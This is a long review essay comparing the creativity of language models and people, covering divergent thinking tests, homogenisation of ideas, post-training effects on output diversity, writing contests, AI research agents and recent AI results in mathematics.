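The study has no human comparison. Wenger and Kenett's figure of 0.738 for people can serve as a rough guide, though the instructions and some of the objects were different. By that figure, the earliest models' ideas were already about 0.24 closer together than people's, so most of today's gap existed in 2023.

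### How many people is one model worth?

Variety also affects how useful it is to ask a model the same question again and again. The best-known estimate comes from Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans*. Their 467 applicants for a master's degree in China did 13 creative tasks, though no one did all of them. The tasks fell into three areas:

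- Two divergent thinking tasks asked for ways to keep warm on a desert island and to pick fruit from a tall tree.
- Six problem-solving tasks included improving a bicycle and promoting an app that rewards people for saving water.
- Five writing tasks included composing an advert for a robot companion and telling a story from a row of emojis.

Sun and colleagues gave the same tasks, in Chinese, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude, Qwen and SparkDesk between April and June 2023. Across all the tasks, the averages for Claude and GPT-4 each ranked at the 52nd percentile of the applicants, and the five models together ranked at the 46th. The models did better on divergent thinking (55th) and problem solving (59th) than on writing (25th).

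Their second result is that ten answers from one model are worth as much as the answers of eight to ten people. They calculated this in four steps:

1. Take ten answers that a model gave to a task.
2. Add the answers of a number of randomly chosen people, and pick the ten highest-rated answers from the combined pool.
3. Work out what share of those ten came from people, averaged over 1,000 random draws of people.
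4. Add more people until their share reaches half. That number of people is the model's equivalent.

The table shows people's share of the top ten, averaged over the tasks.

| People in the pool | Share from people, against GPT-4 | Share from people, against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 5 | 28% | 35% |
| 7 | 37% | 46% |
| 8 | 41% | 52% |
| 10 | 49% | 61% |
| 11 | 52% | 65% |

People reach half at about ten against GPT-4 and about eight against GPT-3.5. Claude was also worth ten people, and Qwen and SparkDesk nine.

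This is less impressive than it sounds. If a model's answers were as good as people's, ten of them would match ten people's, so a result of eight to ten means that one answer from a model was about as likely as one person's answer to make the list. But asking a model ten times is much cheaper than finding ten people.

The top-ten list is also not very selective. When each participant gives one answer, the pool has 20 answers, ten from models and ten from people, so the top ten is the better half.

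Ten GPT-4 answers were equivalent to those of about 14 people on the desert island warmth task and more than 15 on the fruit-picking task, but only about six on the advert. GPT-4 probably did well on the divergent thinking tasks partly because each of its answers contained about 12 valid ideas, compared with fewer than four from each person.

People do better when everyone's ideas are pooled. Sun and colleagues combined all the ideas from each of the two divergent thinking tasks and picked the ten best for each task. People supplied only 26% and 30% of the ideas but 90% and 100% of the top ten, and none of the top ten came from GPT-4. As on the DAT, people's wider spread of scores favours them in a large pool. On the warmth task, GPT-4's best idea per answer scored higher on average than people's (7.3 compared with 6.5, scored as novelty times usefulness), but people's scores varied nearly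 twice as much.

The models' answers also added less after the first ten. When Sun and colleagues mixed the five models' answers and increased the number from 10 to 50, they needed about two more answers to match each additional person. At that rate, 50 answers would match about 30 people. Repetition may be one reason. Another is that the list stays at ten while the pool grows, so an answer has to be better to get onto it.

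Sun and colleagues found that people's answers were less alike than any model's on every task. Among the AUT tasks, the difference was clearest when the task was to think of a new use for a bicycle pedal. The average distance between two people's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.06 between two of GPT-4's. GPT-4's figure covers answers at several temperatures, including low ones, which probably made GPT-4 look more repetitive than it is at ordinary settings. Raising the temperature made the ideas within an answer more varied but had no consistent effect on their rated creativity.

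All of these models date from 2023, so the equivalence is weak evidence about current ones. Also, one group of raters scored people's answers and a different group scored most of the models' answers. Sun and colleagues aligned the two sets of scores using GPT-3.5 answers that both groups had rated, but the alignment may not be exact.

### Ideas that people reach and models miss

A group of people might produce more varied ideas than a model simply because some of them write nonsense, in which case the extra variety would be worth little. Moon and colleagues tested this possibility in October 2026 with their 481 matched pairs of answer sets from people and GPT-5-mini.

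Moon and colleagues scored each set on how far it extends the range of ideas in a pool, by putting two measures on a common scale and averaging them. The first is how isolated an idea is from any dense cluster of similar ideas. For example, uses for a brick cluster around building and weighing things down, so making dye from one is isolated. The second is how poorly an idea fits any single cluster. "Extreme Jenga", a game of stacking bricks, falls between clusters.

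They repeatedly drew 120 sets each from people and GPT-5-mini and scored them together. People's sets scored 1.3 standardised units higher on average, a very large difference. Because GPT-5-mini is only one model, they also compared people's sets of uses for a brick with answers from 66 of the models in Patel and colleagues' collection, one set from each. People were still ahead, by 1.5 units, although this comparison was less strict because each model listed ten uses and people gave about seven.

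To test whether people's extra ideas were any good, Moon and colleagues scored each person's set of ideas against the models' answers alone, giving high scores to people whose ideas the models rarely reached. These scores had almost no relation to originality, with a standardised slope of 0.03 for human ratings and 0.01 for the automatic scorer CLAUS. When people were scored against the 66 models, the slopes were 0.17 and 0.16, so people who went further beyond the models' range were slightly more original.

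*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* is a fair title if "good" means as good as people's other ideas. For the AUT, there is only weak evidence that the ideas the models miss are better than the rest. In two other tasks, college admissions essays and advice about a dishonest roommate, the texts least similar to the models' were rated more creative or original.

Moon and colleagues also found that a model's originality scores are a poor guide to what it adds to a pool of ideas. Among people, sets that added something new tended to receive higher originality scores from CLAUS (a slope of 0.45). Among GPT-5-mini's sets, the relationship was slightly negative (−0.11). A model's answer can therefore earn a high score without adding anything that the other answers lack. CLAUS's bias towards detailed answers may contribute to this result.

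### What happens when people use the models

People who use a model can still reject or change its ideas, so the narrowing should be milder than among models on their own. In *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), De Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and report that using AI made people's work more alike (d = 0.334). If the scores follow bell curves, the typical piece made with AI resembled the others in its group more than about 63% of the pieces made without AI did. They found no sign that unpublished results explained the effect.

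An earlier version, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), also reports that the narrowing was stronger when people developed ideas on a restricted topic than when they did open divergent thinking tasks. Tests such as the AUT may therefore understate the narrowing in everyday work. The narrowing may also persist after people stop using AI.

A loss of variety can be hard to notice when each person's work improves. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which people wrote eight-sentence stories, either alone or with up to five story ideas from an AI model. The AI's ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike.

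Most such experiments compare people who have AI help with people working alone. Researchers at Penn State compared AI with a human partner instead. They randomly assigned people to 68 pairs or to one of 72 partnerships between a person and GPT-4o. The partners took turns on the AUT and on a storytelling task. Roger Beaty, one of the researchers, described the results to McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, an article on the university's website:

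| | Two people | A person and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per object | About 10 | About 12 |
| Words per idea | About 3 (people) | About 13 (GPT-4o) |
| Variety of ideas | Higher, and growing faster over time | Lower |

The partnerships with GPT-4o seemed more original at first, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for GPT-4o's longer answers. People's own ideas were also less varied when they worked with GPT-4o than when they worked with another person. The preprint, *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, reports that working with AI made people's own creative responses worse than working with a human partner did. Clin Lai, one of the researchers, suggested that people may have been less engaged with a machine partner. The study does not show whether people do better or worse with GPT-4o than alone.

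Moon and colleagues compared 193 people who had thought of uses for a fork on their own with 100 who had worked with GPT-4. The unaided people's ideas were more varied, by 0.39 units. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Adding AI to a group does not always make its ideas less varied. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, used a game in which players guess a hidden word and learn how close in meaning each guess is. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and every round after the first began with the best guess so far. Games played only by Gemini 2.5 Flash had the least varied guesses and the lowest scores. In games that mixed people and Gemini, guesses were as varied as in games where a different person played each round, and scores were the highest. The best guess in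 the mixed games averaged 120 points, compared with 113 for people and 95 for Gemini.

The game's design may explain the difference from the Penn State result. Players saw only one word from the previous round, so a person could take a hint from Gemini without reading a long list of its ideas. The players also didn't know that any hints came from a machine. Since the game has one correct answer, it also measures convergent thinking, and the result may not carry over to the AUT.

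## Do models reach their ideas the way people do?

Language models probably don't reach their ideas the way people do. Within a single list, they switch between kinds of idea about as often as people do, but they associate words and judge ideas differently. Researchers cannot watch either process directly, so they infer it from the answers or from activity inside the model or the brain.

Huang and colleagues separate claims about performance, such as a high originality score, from claims about the psychological process behind it. A child and a calculator can both answer 56 to 7 × 8, but the child may have memorised the answer, while the calculator works it out in binary. In work up to June 2026, Huang and colleagues found no evidence that language models have creative mechanisms like people's, but few studies have looked for them, and most of those tested older models.

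### Moving from one idea to the next

Psychologists describe two ways people come up with ideas in the AUT. A persistent person stays with one kind of use, such as using a brick to break a window, then a lock, then a nut. A flexible person switches between kinds, such as using the brick as a dollhouse wall, then an exercise weight, then a coaster.

Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024), in *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared how people and models reach their ideas. They gave 220 students in Amsterdam ten minutes each to list uses for a brick and a paper clip, and two minutes to name animals. Eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Llama 3, did the same tasks. A program sorted the answers into categories and counted a jump whenever an answer was in a different category from the previous answer and also far from it in meaning.

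On the AUT, people and models did not differ significantly in the number of jumps. When naming animals, the models jumped much less than people. The researchers dropped two models because they listed the animals in alphabetical order.

The AUT totals were similar, but people and models differed in some ways. Llama and Gemini were mostly persistent with the brick but mostly flexible with the paper clip. The number of jumps for one object correlated with the number for the other at 0.42 among people and 0.22 among models. People's persistent and flexible lists were about equally original, whereas the models' flexible lists were more original than their persistent ones. With only eight models, that link between flexibility and originality could arise because the better models also happened to jump more. The human results also cover only the 97 to 103 students who wrote at least 18 uses for an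 object, and these students may not be typical.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, also found that people and a model behaved alike, on a different task. They asked 99 people and 99 sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness products each, one at a time, and sorted every idea by type of exercise, psychological need and product form. Each further idea could add up to three new categories, but it added only about one in both groups. Deng and colleagues call this fixation, meaning that early ideas steer later ones. In people, this may happen because an early idea brings related memories to mind. A model can get stuck because it picks each word based on the text so far, including its own earlier ideas.

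People's later ideas also tend to be more original than their earlier ones, perhaps because the obvious answers come first. Domanti and colleagues cite studies suggesting that models show the same pattern. Nath and colleagues did not track how originality changed from earlier to later ideas, so their results don't settle whether models do.

### Associating, reinterpreting and choosing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, separately tested some of the mental steps behind creative ideas. They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with Chinese participants in eight experiments with 60 to 100 people each. On the AUT, with the number of ideas matched, raters scored the models' ideas roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points higher for novelty on a seven-point scale, but the models did worse on several of the individual steps.

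One step was association, which the researchers tested by asking for words related to a prompt word. People's answers were further from the prompt in meaning than any model's, and their lists also drifted further as they went on. In a second task, where each new word had to follow from the one before, GPT-4o's lists drifted about as far as people's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models reach unusual uses through many small steps between neighbouring ideas, while people make longer leaps. But the first task did not ask for originality, so the models may just have followed the instructions more literally. Nath and colleagues looked for leaps in the AUT itself and found about as many in models as in people.

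Another step was seeing a problem in a new way. In one picture puzzle, a man with "W" on his shirt points a stick at a man with "E" on his, and the answer is "white" (W-hit-E). When asked to pick the most creative explanation from four options, people chose the right one more often than GPT-4 Turbo by 46 percentage points and GPT-4o by 31. But when solving such puzzles without options, the two models beat people by 32 and 39 points respectively.

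Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models solve the puzzles by inference, without the change of perspective that people experience as insight. Language may be part of the reason, because the answers were English words and phrases, which Chinese participants would presumably find easier to recognise than to produce. That could explain why people were poor at solving the puzzles, but not why the models were poor at recognising the answers.

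The models' explanations for their choices are weak evidence of whether they reach ideas the way people do. Raters classed about 70% of the models' explanations as logical reasoning, while 72% of people's explanations described reinterpreting parts of the picture. But a model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, so the explanation may not describe the computation behind the choice.

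Zhang and colleagues also studied how people and models judge ideas. People who gave more weight to novelty when rating creativity tended to give less to appropriateness (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-3.5 showed a stronger trade-off (−0.67), while GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed none. Since only the oldest model shared this trade-off with people, it is not a convincing mark of creative thinking. When choosing the most creative of 12 ideas, GPT-4o did slightly worse than people, and the other two models did not differ significantly from them.

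Zhang and colleagues found that three older OpenAI models behaved differently from students on some of the steps. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that AI does not engage in genuine creative thinking.

### A rigid network and average originality

Some psychologists picture memory as a network of linked concepts. In studies, more creative people tend to have networks with shorter routes between distant concepts, which may help them combine those concepts. Domanti and colleagues tested whether the same holds for GPT-4o, using the 81 students and 81 chat sessions from their AUT comparison.

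Besides the AUT, each student and session named animals, named fruit and vegetables, and gave words associated with "building" and "notebook". The researchers linked two words if the same participants tended to give both. They built one network for GPT-4o and one for each half of the students, split by AUT originality, and took four measurements:

- Path length is the average number of links between two words.
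- Clustering is how often a word's neighbours are linked to each other.
- Modularity is how far the network splits into separate groups.
- Resilience is how well the network holds together as the researchers remove its weaker links.

A flexible network has short paths, high clustering, low modularity and high resilience.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Less creative half of students | More creative half of students |
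|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 4.38 | 3.43 | 3.33 |
| Clustering | 0.705 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Modularity | 0.692 | 0.666 | 0.662 |
| Resilience | 77.9 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Average originality on the AUT | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.11 |

Domanti and colleagues had predicted that GPT-4o would fall between the more and less creative halves of the students on both originality and flexibility. It did so on originality, but its network was the most rigid of the three on every measure. As predicted, the more creative students had a more flexible network and more original ideas than GPT-4o. The less creative students also had a more flexible network than GPT-4o, but their ideas were slightly less original, so the predicted link between flexibility and originality did not hold in that comparison.

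That last difference in originality is tiny, so the size of the network gaps is better evidence against the prediction. The two halves of the students had nearly the same path length, while GPT-4o's was about a quarter longer than either. GPT-4o's originality score was still close to the average for the whole group. It should have been well below that of the less creative students if rigidity limited a model's originality as it seems to limit people's.

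Domanti and colleagues suggest that settings such as temperature may play part of the role that mental control plays in people, that some students may have lacked motivation, or that GPT-4o's speed may make up for its rigid network. They tested none of these ideas, and the chat interface does not show the settings.

The method may also be unsuited to a model. The links in the students' network come from 81 different memories, but all 81 chats draw on the same model, so the links in its network depend on which words happened to be sampled together. The result may therefore reveal little about how GPT-4o's knowledge is organised.

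### Comparing models with brains

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) looked at activity inside the models. The researchers used brain scans of 170 people who had each thought of original uses for about 23 objects, and gave the same instructions to 20 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters.

A brain scan and a model's internal numbers can't be compared directly, so the researchers compared patterns of similarity. If a kite and an umbrella produce similar activity in someone's brain and also in the model, the brain and the model match on that pair. Repeating this for every pair of objects gives a score for how well the model matches the brain.

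Larger models more closely matched activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions involved in spontaneous thought, and so did models that scored higher on the AUT. The match had a correlation of 0.55 with model size and 0.52 with AUT score. Both correlations were clearest after a model had read the prompt but before it began to answer, and they weakened once it did. Neither appeared for brain regions that control movement, or in a task where people and models named an object's typical properties.

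These controls make it less likely that the links reflect language processing in general. However, the match was about as close on the property task as on the AUT in most analyses. Each of the two correlations was also weaker when the researchers summarised the models' activity using the method that produced the other. Even a close match would show only that a model and a brain group objects in similar ways, which they could do while producing ideas by different steps.

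Ismayilzada and colleagues also compared versions of one Llama model with different further training. A version trained for creativity matched the brain activity behind highly rated ideas but not the activity behind low-rated ones. A version trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning was negatively aligned with the activity behind highly rated ideas. This suggests that further training can affect how a model handles a creative task.

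### Why models' scores bunch together

In Domanti and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's average originality ranged only from 1.93 to 2.07 across the 81 sessions, while the students' ranged from 1.57 to 2.44. GPT-4o's longer lists explain only part of this difference. Averages over more ideas vary less, but the extra length could make the students' scores at most 1.7 times as spread out as GPT-4o's, and they were about 3.5 times as spread out.

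#### Training on likely text

Models first learn by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may limit how creative models can be, because it teaches them what is typical of the text, while the most creative human answers are outliers.

The explanation is incomplete, because a model that predicts text well learns the rare continuations as well as the common ones. If 1% of the people in its training text used a brick as a drum, it should suggest a drum about 1% of the time. Repeated sessions would then still produce some rare ideas.

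Base models, which have had only this initial training, are much less repetitive than finished chatbots, so the initial training is not enough to explain the bunching.

#### Later training

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot in stages. They usually train it to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones. They often then use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety each stage removes. They used versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how much the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt changed, as a percentage of the base model's average.

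| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating examples | Learning preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary chat version | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety while imitating 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models. The chat version learned from a wider range of sources and lost less variety at that stage, but more during preference training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on the training data as well as the method. That may be why *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compared base and finished versions of five models on storytelling, found that preference training caused most of the loss.

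Less variety can come with better answers. On a story-writing task, the base model's 16 stories were as varied as about seven completely different stories, while the finished versions' stories were as varied as about 2.6. An automatic judge preferred the finished versions' stories more than 97% of the time. On one coding test, about 60% of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers. Training that removes bad answers along with unusual ones would leave scores bunched in the middle, as GPT-4o's were.

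In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked a base version of Llama 3.1 and four versions with further training to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. All five picked 7 most often, but the base model spread its choices fairly evenly while the others strongly favoured 7, so the further training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. In a small contest with human judges, the base models wrote the most original poems.

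None of these experiments used the AUT or the DAT, so the link from later training to bunched scores on those tests is still an inference. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes one attempt to address the problem by training a finished model to switch to a base model's freer style partway through an answer.

#### One model, many people

We should expect a model's ideas to be somewhat similar across sessions, because every session starts from the same trained model, whereas people taking a test draw on different experiences.

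Deng and colleagues tested this by giving each GPT-4o session a different identity. Some sessions played creative fitness entrepreneurs, and others played ordinary characters drawn at random from a large collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. To see how far apart people or sessions started, the researchers counted the categories covered by the first ideas of ten of them. They also measured how quickly each person or session added new categories after that.

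| Group | Categories covered by ten first ideas | New categories per further idea | Distinct combinations of categories among all 990 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | 1.02 | 208 |
| GPT-4o, no identity | 8.7 | 1.02 | 89 |
| GPT-4o, creative entrepreneurs | 12.3 | 0.99 | 164 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary characters | 14.1 | 0.88 | 208 |

Sessions given no identity started much closer together than people did but then explored at the same rate. Giving them ordinary characters closed the gap in starting points, although each session then explored less. Giving them entrepreneurs' identities helped less, perhaps because the model associates entrepreneurs with similar things. When Deng and colleagues also told the sessions to draft short titles and make them more different before writing out the ideas, the sessions with ordinary characters produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 from an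 equal number of people. A similar procedure did not make people's ideas more varied.

This is good evidence that much of the missing variety comes from sampling one model with one prompt. But it is only about the variety of product ideas, and doesn't show whether identities would also spread out originality scores on the AUT.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude that developers can't fix the loss of variety after training. The change they tested, switching off a model's reasoning, restored almost no variety, but they compared answers to identical prompts, whereas Deng and colleagues gave every session a different prompt. Later training may therefore narrow what a model says by default while leaving it able to produce many other ideas.

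Models' default range of ideas may be narrowing. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model. When it was given no identity, ten first ideas covered only 4.2 categories, about half as many as GPT-4o's. The researchers suspect that newer training methods, which put more weight on reliability and following instructions, are the cause, but they did not test this.

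## Do the test results carry over to writing, problem solving and research?

A model's score on divergent thinking tests, high or low, doesn't reliably predict how well it does creative work. Trained writers have usually preferred human prose to a prompted chatbot's, but they preferred the chatbot's once researchers had trained it on the books of the author it had to imitate. AI agents that do their own research have produced careful studies with few new ideas. But Hu and colleagues found that teams of models beat teams of people on practical problems, and in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

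### Haikus, film synopses and very short stories

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tested directly whether success on the DAT goes with success in writing. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna to invent 100 haikus, 100 film synopses of up to 50 words and 100 stories of up to 200 words each. For comparison, they took human haikus from a poetry website and a random sample of synopses from an online film database. They had no human stories, so they could compare the models' stories only with one another.

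They scored the texts with Divergent Semantic Integration (DSI), which applies the idea behind the DAT to whole passages. The DAT gives each word a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a lender or the side of a river. DSI uses vectors from BERT, an older language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. A program removes punctuation and common words such as "the", measures the semantic distance between pairs of the remaining words, and averages the results. A story that connects a lighthouse, a divorce and a swarm of bees should therefore score higher than one about cooking dinner. In earlier research on short human-written stories, DSI correlated strongly with people's ratings of creativity.

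The human haikus and synopses scored significantly higher than those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all three kinds of text. The researchers also measured how much a computer could compress each text, since repetitive writing compresses more easily. By that measure, people's haikus were less repetitive than the models', but the models wrote less repetitive synopses.

People's lead on DSI is weaker evidence than it looks. The human writers were probably more skilled than the average person, as Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues acknowledge, so GPT-4 was compared with stronger writers here than the people it was compared with on the DAT. The human synopses also describe films that already existed, while the models had to make up a film and summarise it at the same length, 50 words. The human haikus kept less to nature, the form's traditional subject, which may have raised their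 scores. A writer can also express a new idea in closely related words and get a low DSI score, and a measure that works on human stories may not work as well on a model's.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude that the DAT results generalise to creative writing. GPT-4 did best on both the DAT and the stories, but with only three models, the same one would come first on both by luck one time in three.

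### Trained writers and ordinary readers

A semantic measure can't show whether a story is good, so other researchers have asked readers. The early results favoured people. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite a story-writing contest that GPT-4 lost to the prize-winning novelist Patricio Pron. They also cite a 2024 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and others, who adapted the Torrance Tests to short stories. Professional writers' stories passed the tests 3 to 10 times as often as the models' stories.

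Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found something different when they trained a model on an author's work. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. They prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the same. They then also trained ChatGPT further (fine-tuned it) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

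The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) seems to describe the same contest with fewer general readers, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The 17% comes from the 2026 paper and the other figures from the 2025 one.

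| AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From a prompt, overall or for quality | 17% | 50–62%, depending on the model |
| After fine-tuning, for writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| After fine-tuning, for likeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

Fine-tuning seems to have removed the habits that made the models' writing recognizable as a machine's. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages generated by prompting but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers tended to reject the passages that looked most machine-made, and clichés explained part of that tendency. These results fit the evidence that later training narrows what a model writes by default without removing its ability to write in other ways. Fine-tuning and generating text typically cost $81 per author.

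Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly praised flow and clarity, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. General readers also hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted passages. They scored 0.08 on an agreement index where 0 means chance, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. A panel of specialists might likewise rank AUT answers differently from the students who often rate them.

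The fine-tuned model's success also shows how little a word test can predict about writing. GPT-4o scored well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the DAT, yet it beat trained writers after fine-tuning. We don't know how Claude would have done with the same training, or whether the training changed GPT-4o's DAT score.

But the contest tested only part of creativity. The prompts specified the content in detail, so neither side had to think of a plot, and the judges rated quality and resemblance, not originality. The result is good evidence that a model can write a convincing passage in an established author's voice, but much weaker evidence that it can develop a new voice or sustain one for a whole novel.

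### Ideas for research

LiveIdeaBench is probably the closest thing to a divergent thinking test for science. According to Huang and colleagues, it gives models only one keyword and asks for research ideas. It covers more than 40 models and 1,180 keywords from 22 scientific fields. A panel of language models scores the answers for originality, feasibility, fluency, flexibility and clarity.

A model's general ability poorly predicted its idea scores. QwQ-32B-preview, a fairly small reasoning model, did about as well as leading models that scored far higher on general benchmarks. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that creative ability is separate from general ability. Unreliable judging could produce the same pattern, though, because noise in the idea scores would weaken their correlation with general ability.

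There are good reasons to worry about using language models as judges. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared language models' ratings of research ideas with those of scientists. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had a model extract the puzzle each paper set out to solve. They then gave 26 models each puzzle and its background, without the paper's own hypotheses, and asked for new ones. They invited the preprints' authors to rate five of the AI hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say whether they would pursue them. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

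Bao and colleagues tested three AI judges, and none of the judges' ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any of these qualities. The judges gave nearly every idea a fairly good score, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Two of the judges also scored the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. On a scale from 1 to 9, DeepSeek-R1 gave the models 7.30 and the authors 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists rated only the AI hypotheses, so their ratings can't show which were more novel.

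Bao and colleagues also measured how varied the hypotheses were. Ordinary chat models proposed ideas similar to one another's, as they do on the AUT, but the seven reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as the human authors'. This is one of the few comparisons in which models have matched people's variety. The task may explain the result, because a specific puzzle limits everyone's answers, while people listing uses for a brick can draw on their own experiences with bricks.

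The models still rarely hypothesized that an expected effect does not exist, for example that a popular drug does nothing for a certain disease. Only 0.8% of the papers contained such a hypothesis, but every model proposed them even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper did contain one, none of the models proposed one. Giving the models more of the paper did not close the gap.

The likelihood that a hypothesis was true affected the scientists' willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty did. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work, although they rated these as less novel. So a model that does well on the AUT by giving the least obvious answers would not necessarily produce hypotheses they wanted to pursue.

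*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises two earlier studies that did compare models' ideas with researchers' ideas. In the first, experts judged a model's ideas more novel than researchers' ideas but less feasible. In the second, experts carried out ideas from both sides. The models' advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished projects based on researchers' ideas higher. The studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. But the results show a weakness in any test that stops at the idea stage, because an idea can seem original when nobody has pursued it because it doesn't work.

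### AI agents as scientists

Newer studies have had agents carry out whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the questions behind two machine-learning papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, one agent paper got a 2 and the other a 1. Both reviewers complained of poorly motivated experiments, bad writing and no novel contribution. Two reviews are a tiny sample, and the reviewers were judging rivals to their own work, but their criticisms were specific. For example, one agent tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed.

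*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, November 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People chose the topics and supplied the computers but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work.

The researchers, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human preprints. Two Gemini models rated the papers on a 10-point scale without seeing who wrote them. The agents' papers scored about 2 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty. If Gemini overrates the novelty of AI work, as one version did in Bao and colleagues' study, the true gap in novelty is larger.

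They also compared 125 agent studies and 166 papers from leading conferences, all on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones.

| Share of papers that | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark | 20% | 90% |
| proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents introduced far fewer novel concepts than the human papers did. The continual-learning figures support that claim much better than the 0.39-point gap does, but they also exaggerate the difference. Leading conferences had selected the human papers partly for novelty, while the agents' studies had gone through no such selection. The agents also got as much credit for negative results as for positive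 ones, so they had little reason to look for a method that beat existing ones.

The agents behaved much like sessions of a chatbot taking the AUT. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader's approach instead of exploring. In most of their studies, the agents found a fault in a test they had built themselves and stopped there. When people and agents asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into something other researchers could use.

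### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows the opposite pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

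The largest batch came from OpenAI in October, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

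These results meet the usual definition of creativity better than any answer on the AUT does. The proofs are new, and they are useful in that they settle questions mathematicians wanted settled. They also avoid the worst form of contamination, because the training data can't include a published solution to a problem that nobody had solved.

Most of the models' results were not counterexamples, which a sceptic could say they found by trying case after case, with more patience than imagination. Counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's results. In djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

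It is harder to tell whether the ideas in the proofs are original. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first impressions. Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative". Both used a technique that Sauer had applied in a recent paper, but on two problems that had almost nothing in common. Another result narrowed down where a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis could lie, a few weeks before the full proof. The paper on this partial result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

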